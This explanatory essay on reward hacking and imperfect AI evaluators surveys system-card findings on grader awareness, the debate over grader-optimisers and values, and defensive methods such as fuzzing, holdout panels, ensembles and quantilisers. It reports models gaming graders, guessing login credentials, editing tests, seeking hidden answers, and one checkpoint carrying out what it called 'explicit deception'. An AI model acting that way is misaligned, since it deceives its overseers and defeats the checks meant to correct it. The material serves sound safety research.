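Anthropic has looked for signs that its models are aware of a grader, both in their writing and in their internal activity. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model from June, describes a tool that translates the model's internal activity at a given word into a short text. Anthropic applied the tool to 50 random points in each of many transcripts from coding tasks used in training. The card distinguishes *nominal* awareness, in which the model only registers that a grader exists, from *exploitative* awareness, in which it considers how the grader will interpret an action.

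Most of the awareness was nominal, and almost none of it appeared in the model's writing. Both kinds of awareness were concentrated in tasks that Anthropic considered at high risk of grader exploitation, and both became more common during training. The tool sometimes produces false information, but a cruder measure of the model's internal activity gave results consistent with these findings.

Anthropic then suppressed the internal signal for grader awareness while the model worked. The model less often described minor decisions as judgement calls, advertised its own good conduct, or declared that it had followed the user's instructions. Its reward also fell, but it solved the problems in mostly the same way. This is good evidence that awareness of a grader affects behaviour, though mainly in how the model presents its work.

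Grader awareness was low in transcripts of real use within Anthropic. However, when the company rewrote training prompts to look more like real use, the same habits of presentation became rarer while grader awareness fell only modestly. Something other than grader awareness must therefore also drive those habits. All these tests used a different version of the model from the one Anthropic released.

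Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for the next version, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, reports how often the model's written reasoning mentions a grader when the prompt didn't bring up grading. At the start of reinforcement learning, this already happened in most of the longer agentic coding episodes, and the rate rose little from there. In training tasks related to alignment and to being helpful, honest and harmless, the rate was around 5% by the end. Anthropic considers awareness of grading more worrying in those tasks because it could undermine oversight.

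Cheating that earned a reward was far rarer than awareness. It occurred in about 0.06% of episodes on a large group of coding tasks, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier Claude models. But the figure is low partly because cheating earned no reward on some of the tasks. On the tasks Anthropic used to compare its most recent models, it flagged attempts to get answers or hidden tests in roughly 20% to 28% of each model's episodes. Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rate.

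Training also rewarded some bad behaviour by accident. A few computer-use tasks opened on a login screen without giving the model a password, so guessing common passwords earned reward. Anthropic then built new tasks with a login screen, and every Claude model it tested tried to guess or find credentials every time. The models may have carried over a habit from the earlier tasks, or they may have inferred that getting past the screen would earn reward. Their guessing fits both explanations, so distinguishing between the two would require changing what the models believe about the reward, as Højmark and colleagues did.

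### Working out what the task requires

Much reasoning about graders may be ordinary inference. A language model receives only text and has to guess who wrote it and what answer they would accept. A careful programmer also asks what hidden tests might check, because the tests reveal what the program is supposed to do. It is also hard to separate a scenario from what lies outside it when the same researcher wrote the story and the scoring. Some of the growth in metagaming may therefore be growth in competence. OpenAI partly agrees, describing metagaming as broadly useful reasoning that does no harm in itself.

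The contrastive method rules out the most innocent version of this explanation. The model can't have chosen comprehensions because it thought users wanted them, since its documents said that users wanted loops. But the style experiments still allow an innocent reading, in which the model treats OpenAI's grader as the best evidence of what OpenAI wants. Similarly, an employee whose company runs an automatic style checker will usually write what the checker accepts, even if the boss once asked for different quotation marks.

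That reading fits the broken promises less well. In one transcript, which Højmark and colleagues chose as an illustration, the late checkpoint restated in its reasoning that the leadership counted any broken commitment as a failure. It wrote that responses usually earn their grade by passing the tests, called its own plan "explicit deception", and carried it out.

Other behaviour looks more like habit than reward-seeking. If an agent keeps announcing that it has followed the instructions after the user has asked it to stop, it isn't adapting to what this user would approve of. A flexible reward-seeker would stop as soon as the announcements no longer earned reward. Habit and reward-seeking can exist in the same model, and they call for different remedies. Training on more varied tasks can expose a habit that earns reward on only some of them, but a reward-seeker can adjust to each new grader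 and keep scoring well.

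## Would an agent with values of its own avoid the problem?

A reward-seeking agent exploits any error it knows of in its evaluator, so some alignment researchers hope to train agents that pursue the intended goal for its own sake. Alex Turner, one of these researchers, argued in 2022 that such agents would avoid the worst of the problem. He also argued that building ever better evaluators would not achieve this for an agent that seeks high scores.

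Turner's usual example is an AI meant to make diamonds. Its designers could build an agent that looks for plans an evaluator will rate as producing many diamonds, or one that cares about diamonds, meaning that its choices depend on what it expects to happen to diamonds. According to *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, the agent that looks for high ratings doesn't care about diamonds. It is a *grader-optimiser*, an agent whose goal is the high evaluation itself.

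This argument is about what drives the agent after training. Turner doesn't object to using an evaluator during training, because an agent rewarded for touching diamonds may come to care about diamonds without ever thinking about reward. He also isn't talking about agents that tamper with the evaluator's software. The evaluator doesn't have to exist, since the objection would also apply to an agent that aimed for plans Albert Einstein would have rated highly.

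### The argument step by step

Turner assumes that any realistic evaluator overrates some plans. He imagines a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. In one version, the son comes to care about working hard, while in the other he cares only about choosing plans that his mother would rate as hard-working. The mother has a crush on the gym teacher and unknowingly gives higher ratings to plans that involve being near the teacher, so the son who cares only about her ratings starts to spend more time around the gym.

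The next premise is that a grader-optimiser has no reason to prefer an accurate high score to a mistaken one. As it becomes more capable, it finds more of the evaluator's mistakes. The son can only work so hard in a day, but errors in the evaluator may inflate a plan's score without limit, so the highest scores probably come from errors. Turner imagines the son discovering a pattern of scribbles on a blackboard that his model of his mother rates at ten million, when good plans usually get eight or nine. The agent is then searching for inputs that its evaluator overrates, even though nobody asked it to.

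So the evaluator has to be right about every plan the agent can find, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train an evaluator that is secure against an agent as intelligent as the evaluator, and about 90% confident even if the evaluator is reasonably smarter. He doesn't expect judging to be easier than producing when the producer knows how the judge works and writes plans to mislead it, though it may usually be easier.

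Turner expects the same failure even with simpler goals. Whether people want diamonds, planted flowers or a single strawberry moved, the agent exploits errors in the evaluation, not vagueness in the goal. He also doesn't think an evaluation of diamonds closely approximates caring about diamonds. If a person obsessed with pink diamonds and a person obsessed with white ones both became superintelligent, they would both make diamonds, but a superintelligence that wanted high diamond ratings probably wouldn't.

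The argument is weaker for present-day agents that can choose only among a few simple actions, because an action that fools the evaluator is unlikely to be among them. Turner still expects serious trouble once an action can be three paragraphs of English. An evaluator that accepts only one plan, written out in advance, can't be fooled, but its designers must already have the plan. The argument applies to agents that are supposed to find plans people couldn't have specified.

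Critics put more hope in better evaluators. An evaluator that sees only a finished plan, such as an instruction to make a certain DNA sequence and release it in a pond, is easy to trick, but it becomes much harder to trick if it also sees all the reasoning behind the plan. The evaluator could also reject any plan that would make the agent more intelligent without improving the evaluator to match. These proposals weaken Turner's premise but don't refute it, because nobody has shown that such an evaluator would be good enough.

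### Using an evaluation without aiming at it

Turner argues that an agent that cares about diamonds doesn't face the same difficulty, even though it still has to judge its plans, because using an evaluation is different from aiming at one. If he thinks of five things to do with his brother and picks the one that sounds the most fun, he is trying to have fun. If his only goal were to find and carry out the plan that he would *rate* as the most fun, he would be a grader-optimiser, and a plan that merely tricked him into a high rating would fully meet his goal.

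Turner also sketches a program for an agent with values. It starts with a plan to do nothing, draws five possible changes, and predicts the result of each. It adopts the first change that increases the predicted number of diamonds, then draws five more, and stops when it can't find an improvement.

This is an ordinary generate-and-test loop, with an evaluator that can make mistakes. Turner hopes that the agent also uses its values to decide what to think about. Imagining in detail a superintelligence that is trying to deceive it would probably not lead to more diamonds, so the agent has a reason to avoid imagining one. He compares this to a man who is kind everywhere except in one holiday home, where he becomes violent. If the man knows this while he is somewhere else, he can stay away from the home.

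Turner adds that a value doesn't have to be reliable in every situation, only in those its owner gets into. A grader-optimiser's evaluator, by contrast, has to withstand the worst input the agent can find. A person's liking for sweets consists of thousands of small tendencies, and someone who lost one of them, such as salivating at the word "candy", would still like sweets.

Turner accepts that an agent with values can still be badly wrong. In one reader's example, the hard-working son learns that brain surgery can cure some conditions, asks a friend to operate on him to make him less distractible, and dies. Turner replies that the boy did overrate a plan, but he wasn't searching for one that he would overrate.

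How much this difference matters depends on how many decisions the agent makes. Suppose one plan in a million fools the evaluator completely, and the agent considers five random plans for each decision. It will almost never encounter such a plan in a single decision, but if it makes a thousand decisions a day, it has an 84% chance of encountering at least one within a year. A grader-optimiser that can work out how to construct such a plan needs only one decision. Not looking for errors therefore delays the problem, but an agent that runs for long enough also has to recognise and avoid dangerous plans.

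One part of an agent may also produce plans that mislead another part. In Turner's example, a person who wants a golden laptop tells themselves that buying it would stimulate the economy and so help others. Their desire for luxury has shaped the plan to appeal to their desire to do good. An agent with values can therefore have the same problem as a grader-optimiser. Turner expects the problem to disappear once an agent is intelligent enough to reconcile its values, but this is speculation.

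### Strong selection on slightly wrong values

The most serious objection is that Turner compares a flawed evaluator with flawless values. Any agent that achieves unusual things has to select its plans very strongly, whatever its internal design. People also have to instil the right values in the agent, and they can get this slightly wrong too. The mother might end up with a son who values difficult challenges, enrols in harder and harder courses, and gets worse and worse grades. Developers might reward an agent for a picture of diamonds that they mistake for real ones, or teach it to value clear, pretty rocks instead of diamonds. An agent with that second value could make real diamonds throughout its training and later cover the world in quartz, without ever fooling an evaluator.

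Turner replies that imperfect values often work well enough. For example, people love their mothers in different ways and to different degrees, and none of these ways is exactly correct. This is a good answer if the error is a weak or missing tendency, but it doesn't help with the quartz, where the agent strongly values the wrong object. The critics have the stronger argument here, since Turner doesn't show that agents will rarely value the wrong object.

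They also argue that developers need an accurate evaluator to instil the right values, because training will reward a picture of a diamond if the evaluator can't tell it from a real one. Turner answers that during training the evaluator only has to judge what the agent actually does, and only until the agent is capable enough to protect its values itself. A grader-optimiser's evaluator has to be right about everything the agent might think of, even after the agent has become far more intelligent.

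This difference is real. One critic concedes that an evaluator 80% of the way to accurate judgement might be enough to instil values, while a grader-optimiser might need one more than 99% of the way there. But reinforcement learning can quickly find an evaluator's weakness, as it did with the padded explanations of gate decisions, so the evaluator can end up scoring many misleading attempts before the agent has settled values.

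An agent that aims at evaluations also has some advantages. People can change what it does after training by changing the evaluator. They also don't have to decide in advance exactly what they want. If they aren't sure whether diamonds or sapphires are better, the evaluator can give its highest rating to a plan that helps them work it out. An agent with values of its own has a reason to prevent any change to those values. Turner counts this as a strength because it keeps good values from drifting, but it would protect bad values just as well.

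### Who decides which plans are tricks?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected that Turner's account leaves out the designer. Suppose a designer wants diamonds, and the agent also wants diamonds but understands the word a little differently. The agent then finds an easy way to make something that only it counts as a diamond. The designer would see this as exploiting a loophole, while the agent would see it as an excellent idea. The agent can avoid plans that would trick it by its own standards, but it has no reason to avoid plans that only the designer would consider tricks.

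Another critic gives the example of a process that uses less energy but leaves impurities in the diamonds. With a huge number of factories, even a 0.001% saving is worth a lot, so the agent studies exactly how impure a stone can be before it stops being a diamond. The designers may never have settled that question. The agent doesn't mean to deceive anyone, but it is now exploring borderline cases of the concept they tried to teach it.

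Turner replies that differing from someone is not the same as searching for differences. If he likes lattes and his child prefers mochas, the child isn't looking for drinks that he would overrate. Critics answer that a grader-optimiser doesn't prefer errors for their own sake either. It is indifferent to whether a high score is deserved, just as an agent with values of its own is indifferent to what its designer meant by "diamond". Nobody has measured how far each agent's preferred plan is from the one people would want, which is the difference that matters.

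### Does it help to consider only a few plans?

Realistic agents usually consider two or three plans, not every possible one. This alone provides little safety, because with so few candidates the result depends mostly on the generator, which may have learned what the evaluator overrates. Turner's argument therefore depends on the agent's values also shaping which plans it considers, as he believes they do.

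Considering only a few candidates also has a drawback. One critic says from personal experience that considering more plans, and stranger ones, makes a person more likely to find an excellent plan but also more likely to talk themselves into a terrible one. They can adjust how widely they search, or improve their judgement so that they can safely search more widely. The critic asks whether a person who searches very widely and takes the best-rated plan doesn't become a grader-optimiser at some point.

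Turner says that even when a person with values of their own searches widely, the search is a means to something else. They wouldn't be eager to receive the plan they would rate highest of all possible plans. They might be curious about it, but they wouldn't want to carry it out just because they rated it highly.

Another participant in the debate explained how an agent might reach this conclusion. The agent uses its own evaluator to score the plan "search as widely as possible and do whatever scores highest". The plan scores low because the evaluation factors in the evaluator's own mistakes and the fact that such a search would find them, so the agent searches less widely.

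This is a coherent way for an evaluator to protect itself, but it only works against errors the agent can anticipate. KataGo did not mark its judgements of ring-shaped groups as doubtful, and it kept falling for the same trap. An agent may know that its judgement is fallible and still not know which plans it is misjudging.

### An evaluator inside the brain

Byrnes has also proposed a model of the brain in which a generator and an evaluator sit inside one agent and both keep learning. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes the model as dividing the whole brain into two interacting systems. The *learning subsystem* learns from experience during an animal's life. The *steering subsystem*, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly innate. Byrnes presents much of this as his own hypothesis, not established neuroscience.

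In this model, a decision begins when the *thought generator*, roughly the cortex, produces a thought such as "I'll go to the gym". Hundreds or thousands of *thought assessors* then each predict one thing about it, such as whether something sweet is coming or whether it will lead to tears. The steering subsystem's innate circuits have no concept of a gym, but they can use these predictions as a kind of scorecard. They combine the predictions with signals such as hunger and pain to produce an overall evaluation called *valence*. If the valence is good, the thought persists and can lead to action. If it is bad, the brain drops the thought and the generator produces another, perhaps "What if I went to the café instead?"

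The thought generator learns to produce thoughts that score well, so it is training against an evaluator, and earlier sections gave many reasons to distrust that kind of training. But the assessors also learn, by a different rule: each compares its prediction with the signal that the steering subsystem later produces. If an assessor predicts that a plan will lead to something sweet and nothing sweet arrives, it predicts less sweetness next time. If the generator's learning rule could also adjust the assessors, it would push every score as high as possible.

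The steering subsystem can also overrule a learned judgement. Suppose an animal has learned that a signal precedes an unpleasant, extremely salty taste. If the animal later becomes short of salt, its learned assessment still rates the signal as bad, but another assessor predicts the taste of salt. The steering subsystem's innate circuits respond to that prediction by making the thought of the signal attractive.

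The model helps clarify that Turner objects only to agents that have an idea of their own evaluator and plan to get a high rating from it. A hedonist does this by trying to have pleasant feelings about their life instead of trying to live well. Turner does not object to agents merely doing what their evaluator rates highly. In a sense, everyone does that, since people do what they feel motivated to do.

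The model also partly supports his claim that agents protect their values. The assessors evaluate thoughts about the future self like any other thoughts, so a parent who expects nihilist philosophy to make them stop caring about their children will be somewhat reluctant to read it.

However, the brain has clear weaknesses as a template for safe AI. Its evaluator learns from a mistake only after it happens, which is too late if the plan can't be undone. The innate signals are only stand-ins for what an animal needs, so a calorie-free sweetener can satisfy the prediction of sweetness without providing food. And nobody chooses exactly which values a person ends up with. Developers who copied this design might well get an agent with values of its own, but they would still have to make sure those were the values they intended.

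### Definitions and predictions

Part of the disagreement is about words. Byrnes thought Turner was really objecting to simple evaluators that never change, look only at consequences and have to judge an enormous range of strange plans. He pointed out that an evaluator made of a billion graded patterns could lose a few of them and still work, so tolerance of small errors isn't unique to values. After they talked, Turner attributed much of the disagreement to his own unclear writing. He clarified that an agent is doing grader-optimisation when the evaluator's output is the main or only thing it tries to increase, and that containing an evaluator isn't enough.

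Another critic still couldn't see why Turner's sketch of a diamond-making program wasn't a grader-optimiser, since the program chooses plans by the output of an evaluator. Whether an agent meets Turner's definition depends on why it plans, which a reader can't tell from a few lines of code.

Turner also argued that a grader-optimising design works against itself. Critics replied that the agent alone has no such conflict, just as a man who wants only to *believe* that he owns diamonds has a strange but consistent goal. Turner agreed that he meant the conflict between the agent and the people trying to control it. In that sense, an agent with the wrong values also conflicts with those people.

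Other disagreements are about what will happen. Turner thinks rewarding a pretrained model for collecting diamonds could plausibly make it care about diamonds, and he expects it would keep this value as it became more intelligent. Critics are less sure of either claim. They point out that if people could edit their own brains, some would probably destroy themselves through carelessness.

In one exchange, a defender of Turner's view argued that grader-optimisation needs both an evaluator without exploitable errors and an agent that aims for high ratings from it, while the alternative needs only an agent that aims at the right thing. The critic replied that both approaches face the same underlying difficulty of accurately judging what the system produces. By the end, the defender still thought values were the more promising approach but agreed this wasn't obvious. Both thought it would help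 to be able to read an agent's reasons for a plan, because people could then approve a plan made for the right reasons without predicting all of its consequences.

### What evidence would separate the views?

The o3 experiments in the previous section are evidence against assuming that training will make agents care about the task by default, but they don't show whether an agent that did care would be safer.

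Researchers could test Turner's account by giving an agent tasks where they can measure the true value of every plan. They would also give it a tool that searches for plans the agent would rate highly, and let the agent choose how many candidates the tool examines. A grader-optimiser should choose as many as it can. An agent that cares about the task should limit the search, or distrust the winning plan and check it in some other way. If agents that otherwise pursued the task faithfully also chose the largest possible search, Turner's claim that they protect their own judgement would look much weaker.

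To test the critics' main objection, researchers would need to compare two groups of agents trained with the same flawed feedback, such as rewards that are sometimes given for pictures of diamonds. One group would act on whatever values it had learned. The other would search for plans that score highly with an evaluator trained on the same feedback. The researchers would then let both groups plan further ahead and measure how many real diamonds they made. If only the second group made fewer, this would support Turner. If both did, the critics would be right that strong selection is dangerous whether the error is in the agent's values or in an evaluator. The experiments on overoptimisation described earlier varied how hard a system searched against an evaluator, so they cover only the second group.

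Researchers would also have to test the agents in situations where the intended value and similar ones lead to different behavior. In a video game where the coin is always at the far right, an agent that values coins behaves the same as one that values reaching the right-hand edge. Moving the coin shows which value training has produced. For an agent working in the real world, researchers would first have to think of a comparable test, and the quartz example shows how easily they could miss one.

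## How should an imperfect evaluator be tested and used?

Developers will have to work with evaluators that make mistakes, whatever values an agent ends up with. They can test an evaluator for mistakes before relying on it, and use its scores in ways that limit the damage from mistakes they miss.

### Why agreement with people isn't enough

Developers usually test an evaluator by comparing its verdicts with people's on a fixed set of candidates. Such a set may contain few of the high-scoring candidates that selection favors. Best-of-64 often picks from the top-scoring 1%, but a random test set of 500 contains only about five such candidates. The evaluator could be wrong about all five and still agree with people 99% of the time. A better test is to run best-of-64 on a few hundred tasks and have people judge the candidates it selects.

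Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, surveyed roughly 150 evaluators for robots. None of the agreement rates they collected were measured on candidates found by searching for the evaluator's errors. They consider such rates adequate for choosing training examples or comparing finished robots, where occasional errors average out. When an evaluator provides the training reward or decides whether a robot may act, the generator can find the evaluator's weak spots, and a single one can make the score useless.

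An agreement rate also depends on the kind of candidate. One evaluator in the survey was eight percentage points less accurate on video from a simulator than on recordings of real robots doing the same tasks. A rate measured on few candidates is imprecise, and agreement on 90 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate between about 83% and 94%.

### Looking for bugs before training

*Fuzzing* tests software by feeding it many odd inputs to find ones it mishandles. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, applied it to evaluators for mathematical answers, an agent's calls to software tools, and short programs. Each evaluator had a version with deliberate but realistic bugs and a stricter version. For example, the buggy mathematics evaluator accepted an answer if the first number in it was the right one.

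Ray generated candidates whose correctness was known in advance, ran the buggy and strict versions of each evaluator on them, and recorded where the two disagreed. The buggy versions accepted 83% of the wrong mathematical answers, 87% of the wrong tool calls and 56% of the wrong programs. The strict versions accepted none, though this shows only that they handled these cases.

The record can also be used to identify which repairs matter most. Requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced the number of wrong mathematical answers accepted from 100 out of 120 to 28. Adding a check for contradictory answers eliminated none of those 28, but a stricter comparison of numbers then eliminated all of them.

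A simple search that drew from a fixed pool of answer templates found a wrong answer that the mathematics evaluator accepted within two tries in 94 of 100 trials, and within four tries in all of them. The pool contained many exploits, so a real generator might take longer, but it would also get far more than four tries. When Ray let a search keep and modify whatever scored well, the buggy evaluator's average reward reached 0.97 while only 15% of the answers were correct. With the strict evaluator, the average reward was 0.76 and 76% of the answers were correct.

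Ray also tried some existing tools. One, math-verify, accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. All ten contained the expected number but lacked the final answer that Ray's rules required, so the result partly reflects a difference in what each accepts. Another tool rejected all 80 wrong tool calls, but only because it couldn't read them, and it would presumably have rejected correct calls in the same format. A fuzzing test therefore needs correct candidates as well as wrong ones.

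### Auditing software tests

The same method can show how often a set of software tests accepts a faulty program. The auditor collects programs known to be wrong and counts how many pass. Ray did this with 16 wrong programs and 4 correct ones. A weak evaluator, which ran only the visible tests and also accepted programs that merely printed the expected output, accepted all 20. With hidden tests and a check on what each program returned, the evaluator rejected all 16 wrong ones. Ray chose both the programs and the weaknesses, so the result doesn't estimate how often the test suites of real projects accept wrong programs. Stroebl and colleagues' hidden tests, described earlier, are better evidence that ordinary suites let wrong programs through.

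An agent that can run code may also be able to reach the tests themselves. In 2025, NIST, the US standards agency, reported that agents had edited the tests or the scoring code. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, agents had searched a project's history for later versions of the code, which could include the fix. When another evaluator blocked access to a website that hosted many benchmark answers, the models' performance fell by about 15%.

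NIST also describes benchmarks that researchers made impossible to solve honestly. These are useful for auditing because any pass must come from cheating or a scoring error, so nobody has to judge the solutions.

### A panel the generator has never met

Fuzzing finds only the errors that somebody thought to try, and a robot may learn to exploit others during training. Wan and colleagues propose also scoring the robot's behaviour with a panel of evaluators that it never trained against. At each checkpoint, the panel examines the attempts that the training evaluator passed, and the developers record the fraction it rejects. This fraction should rise if the robot has learned to satisfy only the training evaluator.

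They also propose measuring how much of the improvement carries over:

share confirmed = change in the panel's score / change in the training evaluator's score.

If training raises the training evaluator's pass rate from 50% to 90% and the panel's from 48% to 58%, the panel's gain is a quarter of the training evaluator's (10 points against 40). This ratio is negative when the panel's score falls while the training evaluator's rises. Developers should report both changes as well as the ratio, because the ratio is unstable when the training evaluator's score has barely changed.

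Nobody has yet run this test on a learned evaluator for robots. In Mahmoud and colleagues' similar test with medical rubrics, described earlier, the panel's preference reversed once it stopped using the training evaluator's rubric. A panel can reveal only errors it doesn't share with the training evaluator, so it should use different instructions as well as different models.

Developers also have to keep the panel out of the selection loop. If they try twenty training runs and choose the one the panel rates highest, they have done best-of-20 with the panel as the evaluator.

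### Why a calibrated guarantee expires

Some evaluators come with a statistical guarantee, often from a method called *conformal prediction*. In a simple version, developers collect 99 of the agent's plans that they know are bad, score them, and set the pass mark at the fifth-highest score. A new bad plan from the same agent is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. Barring ties, it beats the mark only if it ranks in the top five, so it passes 5% of the time.

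This argument makes no assumption about how good the evaluator is, but it requires the new plan to come from the same source as the other 99. Selecting the plan by its score is enough to violate that requirement. If the agent drafts ten bad plans and submits the highest-scoring one, that plan passes 39% of the time.

Retraining the agent against the evaluator breaks the guarantee, which was valid only for the frozen agent, and nobody can calculate the effect in advance. Training makes high-scoring plans more common, including bad ones, so the old plans no longer show how the new bad ones will score.

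The obvious remedy is to collect new bad plans after every round of training and reset the threshold. Wan and colleagues also describe methods that recalibrate continuously as outcomes arrive. These control the error rate only over the long run, so an early error could still be a plan whose effects nobody can undo.

### Stopping early

The simplest way to use an imperfect evaluator more safely is to give it fewer candidates. To find the right number, developers need to know how true value varies with the score. Let u be a candidate's rank by score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and let v(u) be the average true value of candidates at that rank. Best-of-N multiplies a candidate's probability by N·u^(N−1), as shown earlier, so

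average true value of the winner = ∫ v(u) · N·u^(N−1) du, over u from 0 to 1.

Suppose an evaluator ranks candidates perfectly except at the top. True value equals rank, v(u) = u, up to u = 0.95, but the top-scoring 5% are exploits with no value. The integral then equals N/(N + 1) × 0.95^(N+1). A single candidate has an average value of 0.45. Choosing the highest-scoring of four raises the average to 0.62, the maximum, but choosing from ten gives 0.52 and choosing from fifty gives only 0.07.

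*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) provides a program, HedgeTune, that finds this peak from a sample of candidates whose scores and true values are both known. The true values can come from people or from an evaluator too expensive for everyday use. Developers need the sample only once, but they have to recalibrate with a new one when the generator changes.

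The program looks for the point where the curve stops rising. The curve is guaranteed to turn at most once only if v has a single peak, although Khalaf and colleagues state that it turns at most once whatever the true values are. If mediocre and outstanding scores both indicate good candidates but high scores in between don't, the curve can rise, fall and rise again, so developers should check the whole curve before trusting the first peak.

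Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule that needs no true values. It fits two overlapping normal distributions to each problem's scores and assumes that the one with the higher average contains the right answers. From their averages and spreads it estimates the turnover scale n*, described earlier, and stops there if the wrong answers' scores seem to vary more than the right answers'. The rule takes almost no compute, but it mistakes wrong answers for right ones if the wrong ones score higher on average. An agent that drafts only eight commands also has too few scores to estimate two distributions. Since n* can be far too high, it is better used as an upper limit than as a target.

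### Combining several evaluators

A developer can also average the scores of several evaluators, called an *ensemble*. How much this helps depends on how often they make the same mistakes. If each of m evaluators has errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/m).

Averaging the scores of five evaluators reduces the error variance by 80% if their errors are independent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the reduction is 40%, and adding more evaluators cannot raise it above 50%. Averaging doesn't remove a bias that all the evaluators share, such as overrating long answers.

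A more cautious version subtracts a penalty when the evaluators disagree, or uses the lowest of their scores. Wan and colleagues describe similar methods in robotics. One, MOPO, trains several models to predict what an action will do, and lowers the value of plans whose predicted results are uncertain. These methods assume that evaluators disagree where they are wrong. When evaluators share an error, they agree, so a plan they all overrate gets a high average score and no penalty.

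An ensemble of m evaluators takes about m times as much computation as one. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), cited by Yu and colleagues, conclude in their title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Copies of one model with different random starting points are easy to make but likely to share errors. Models from different families, or a model combined with an ordinary program that runs tests, should share fewer.

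### Penalising unfamiliar candidates

Yu and colleagues' method, which they call *caution*, needs only one evaluator. It assumes that the evaluator is reliable on ordinary candidates and unreliable on strange ones, and it lowers the scores of strange ones:

adjusted score = score − λ × (prediction error)².

The prediction error comes from a second, smaller network, trained on ordinary answers to predict the internal values that the reward model computes as it processes an answer. Its predictions are good for answers like the ones it was trained on and bad for unusual ones. λ sets the strength of the penalty.

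The small network was trained only on school mathematics, then used on school mathematics and two harder sets of questions. The table shows accuracy when choosing among 512 answers.

| Rule | School mathematics | Harder mathematics | Varied reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Highest adjusted score | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Most familiar answer, ignoring the score | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

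On school mathematics, the adjusted score at 512 answers beat the original score's peak of 79.3%. On the harder sets, the best rule did not use the reward model, so by that point using its scores did more harm than good. A developer can find out whether the evaluator helps by comparing these three rules on a few hundred questions with known answers.

The extra computation is about the same as scoring each answer a second time. The penalty also worked without precise tuning. But a more accurate small network gave worse results, because it also predicted the values for strange answers well and so no longer marked them as strange.

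In one of the paper's examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. In another, the penalty moved a short, correct answer from 976th to first. The long answer ignored the required format and the short one followed it, so the penalty may help partly by detecting the right format.

A penalty on unfamiliar answers can fall as heavily on a plan that solves a problem in a new way as on one that exploits a bug, and it misses common mistakes. The method also needs ordinary answers produced before any training against the evaluator. Otherwise, the small network would be trained on the generator's exploits too, and they would count as familiar.

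### Limiting how far selection can go

Instead of changing the scores, developers can limit how strongly the scores affect the choice. Let w be the factor by which a selection rule multiplies a candidate's probability, and let ε be the evaluator's root-mean-square error on the generator's ordinary output. By a standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz), the average error on the chosen candidates is at most

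ε × √(average of w²),

where the average is over ordinary output. For best-of-N, w is N·u^(N−1), so the average of w² is N²/(2N − 1), or about N/2. With 100 candidates, the average error on the winners can be up to seven times the error that an ordinary test measures.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that the loss from best-of-N really does grow like ε√N on some problems. Their method, a form of *regularised best-of-N*, separates the number of candidates from the strength of selection by giving each candidate the weight

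w = max(0, (score − c)/β).

The developer chooses β, and the method sets c so that the weights average 1. It then goes through the candidates in turn, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts. Candidates that score below c are never accepted, and for the rest the weight rises only in proportion to the score, so an extremely high score can't dominate. Drawing more candidates makes the calculation more exact without making the selection more extreme, so the guaranteed quality doesn't fall as N grows.

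Huang and colleagues tested this on school mathematics with four reward models and up to 8,192 answers per question. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to the generator alone.

| Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | Regularised |
|---|---|---|
| OASST | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ArmoRM | +13.1% | +12.4% |

The method prevented harm from the weakest evaluator and made little difference with the strongest. The comparison favours the method because the team used the best β in each case but didn't look for the best N. Yu and colleagues object that the method is too conservative, since it treats all unlikely candidates as equally suspect, and that it struggles to beat best-of-N with a well-chosen N. The theoretically best β depends on the size of the evaluator's errors, so developers need some true values to set it.

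*Soft best-of-N*, which Khalaf and colleagues study, is easier to add to an existing system. It draws N candidates and picks one with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). At λ = 0 the choice is random, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-N. In one experiment, they took 60,000 answers and reversed the relation between score and true value for the top-scoring 5%. With about 50 or more candidates, soft best-of-N with the best λ achieved about 10% more true value than ordinary best-of-N. Where a reward model conflicted with the true value throughout, the best λ was zero, so it was best to choose at random.

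### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor's *quantiliser* gives a guarantee without any information about where the evaluator is wrong. Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, and MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), describes the rule. The quantiliser starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those people would take, weighted by how likely they are to take them. It ranks the actions by the evaluator's score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their trusted probabilities. With q = 1 it imitates the trusted distribution, and as q shrinks it approaches taking the highest-scoring action.

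*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to choosing from a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. A randomly chosen apple is very probably safe, even without inspection. An agent that searched for the highest-scoring apple might find the rotten one every time.

The guarantee has a short proof. Let P(a) be the trusted probability of action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantiliser takes it. The quantiliser discards every action outside the top fraction q and scales up the rest so that their probabilities add up to 1. No probability therefore grows by more than a factor of 1/q:

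Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q.

The exact definition in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) preserves this when several actions tie at the cut-off. Now let C(a) ≥ 0 be the hidden cost of the action, meaning any harm that the score leaves out. Then

expected cost = Σ Q(a)C(a) ≤ Σ P(a)C(a)/q = (1/q) × expected cost under the trusted distribution.

Suppose one in 10,000 of the commands that a company's administrators would run to free disk space wipes a database and costs $1 million. A command chosen at random then has an expected cost of $100. With q = 0.1, the quantiliser's expected cost is at most $1,000, and it wipes the database at most once in 1,000 choices. These limits hold even if the evaluator gives the harmful command its highest score, in which case an agent that always took the highest-scoring command would wipe the database every time.

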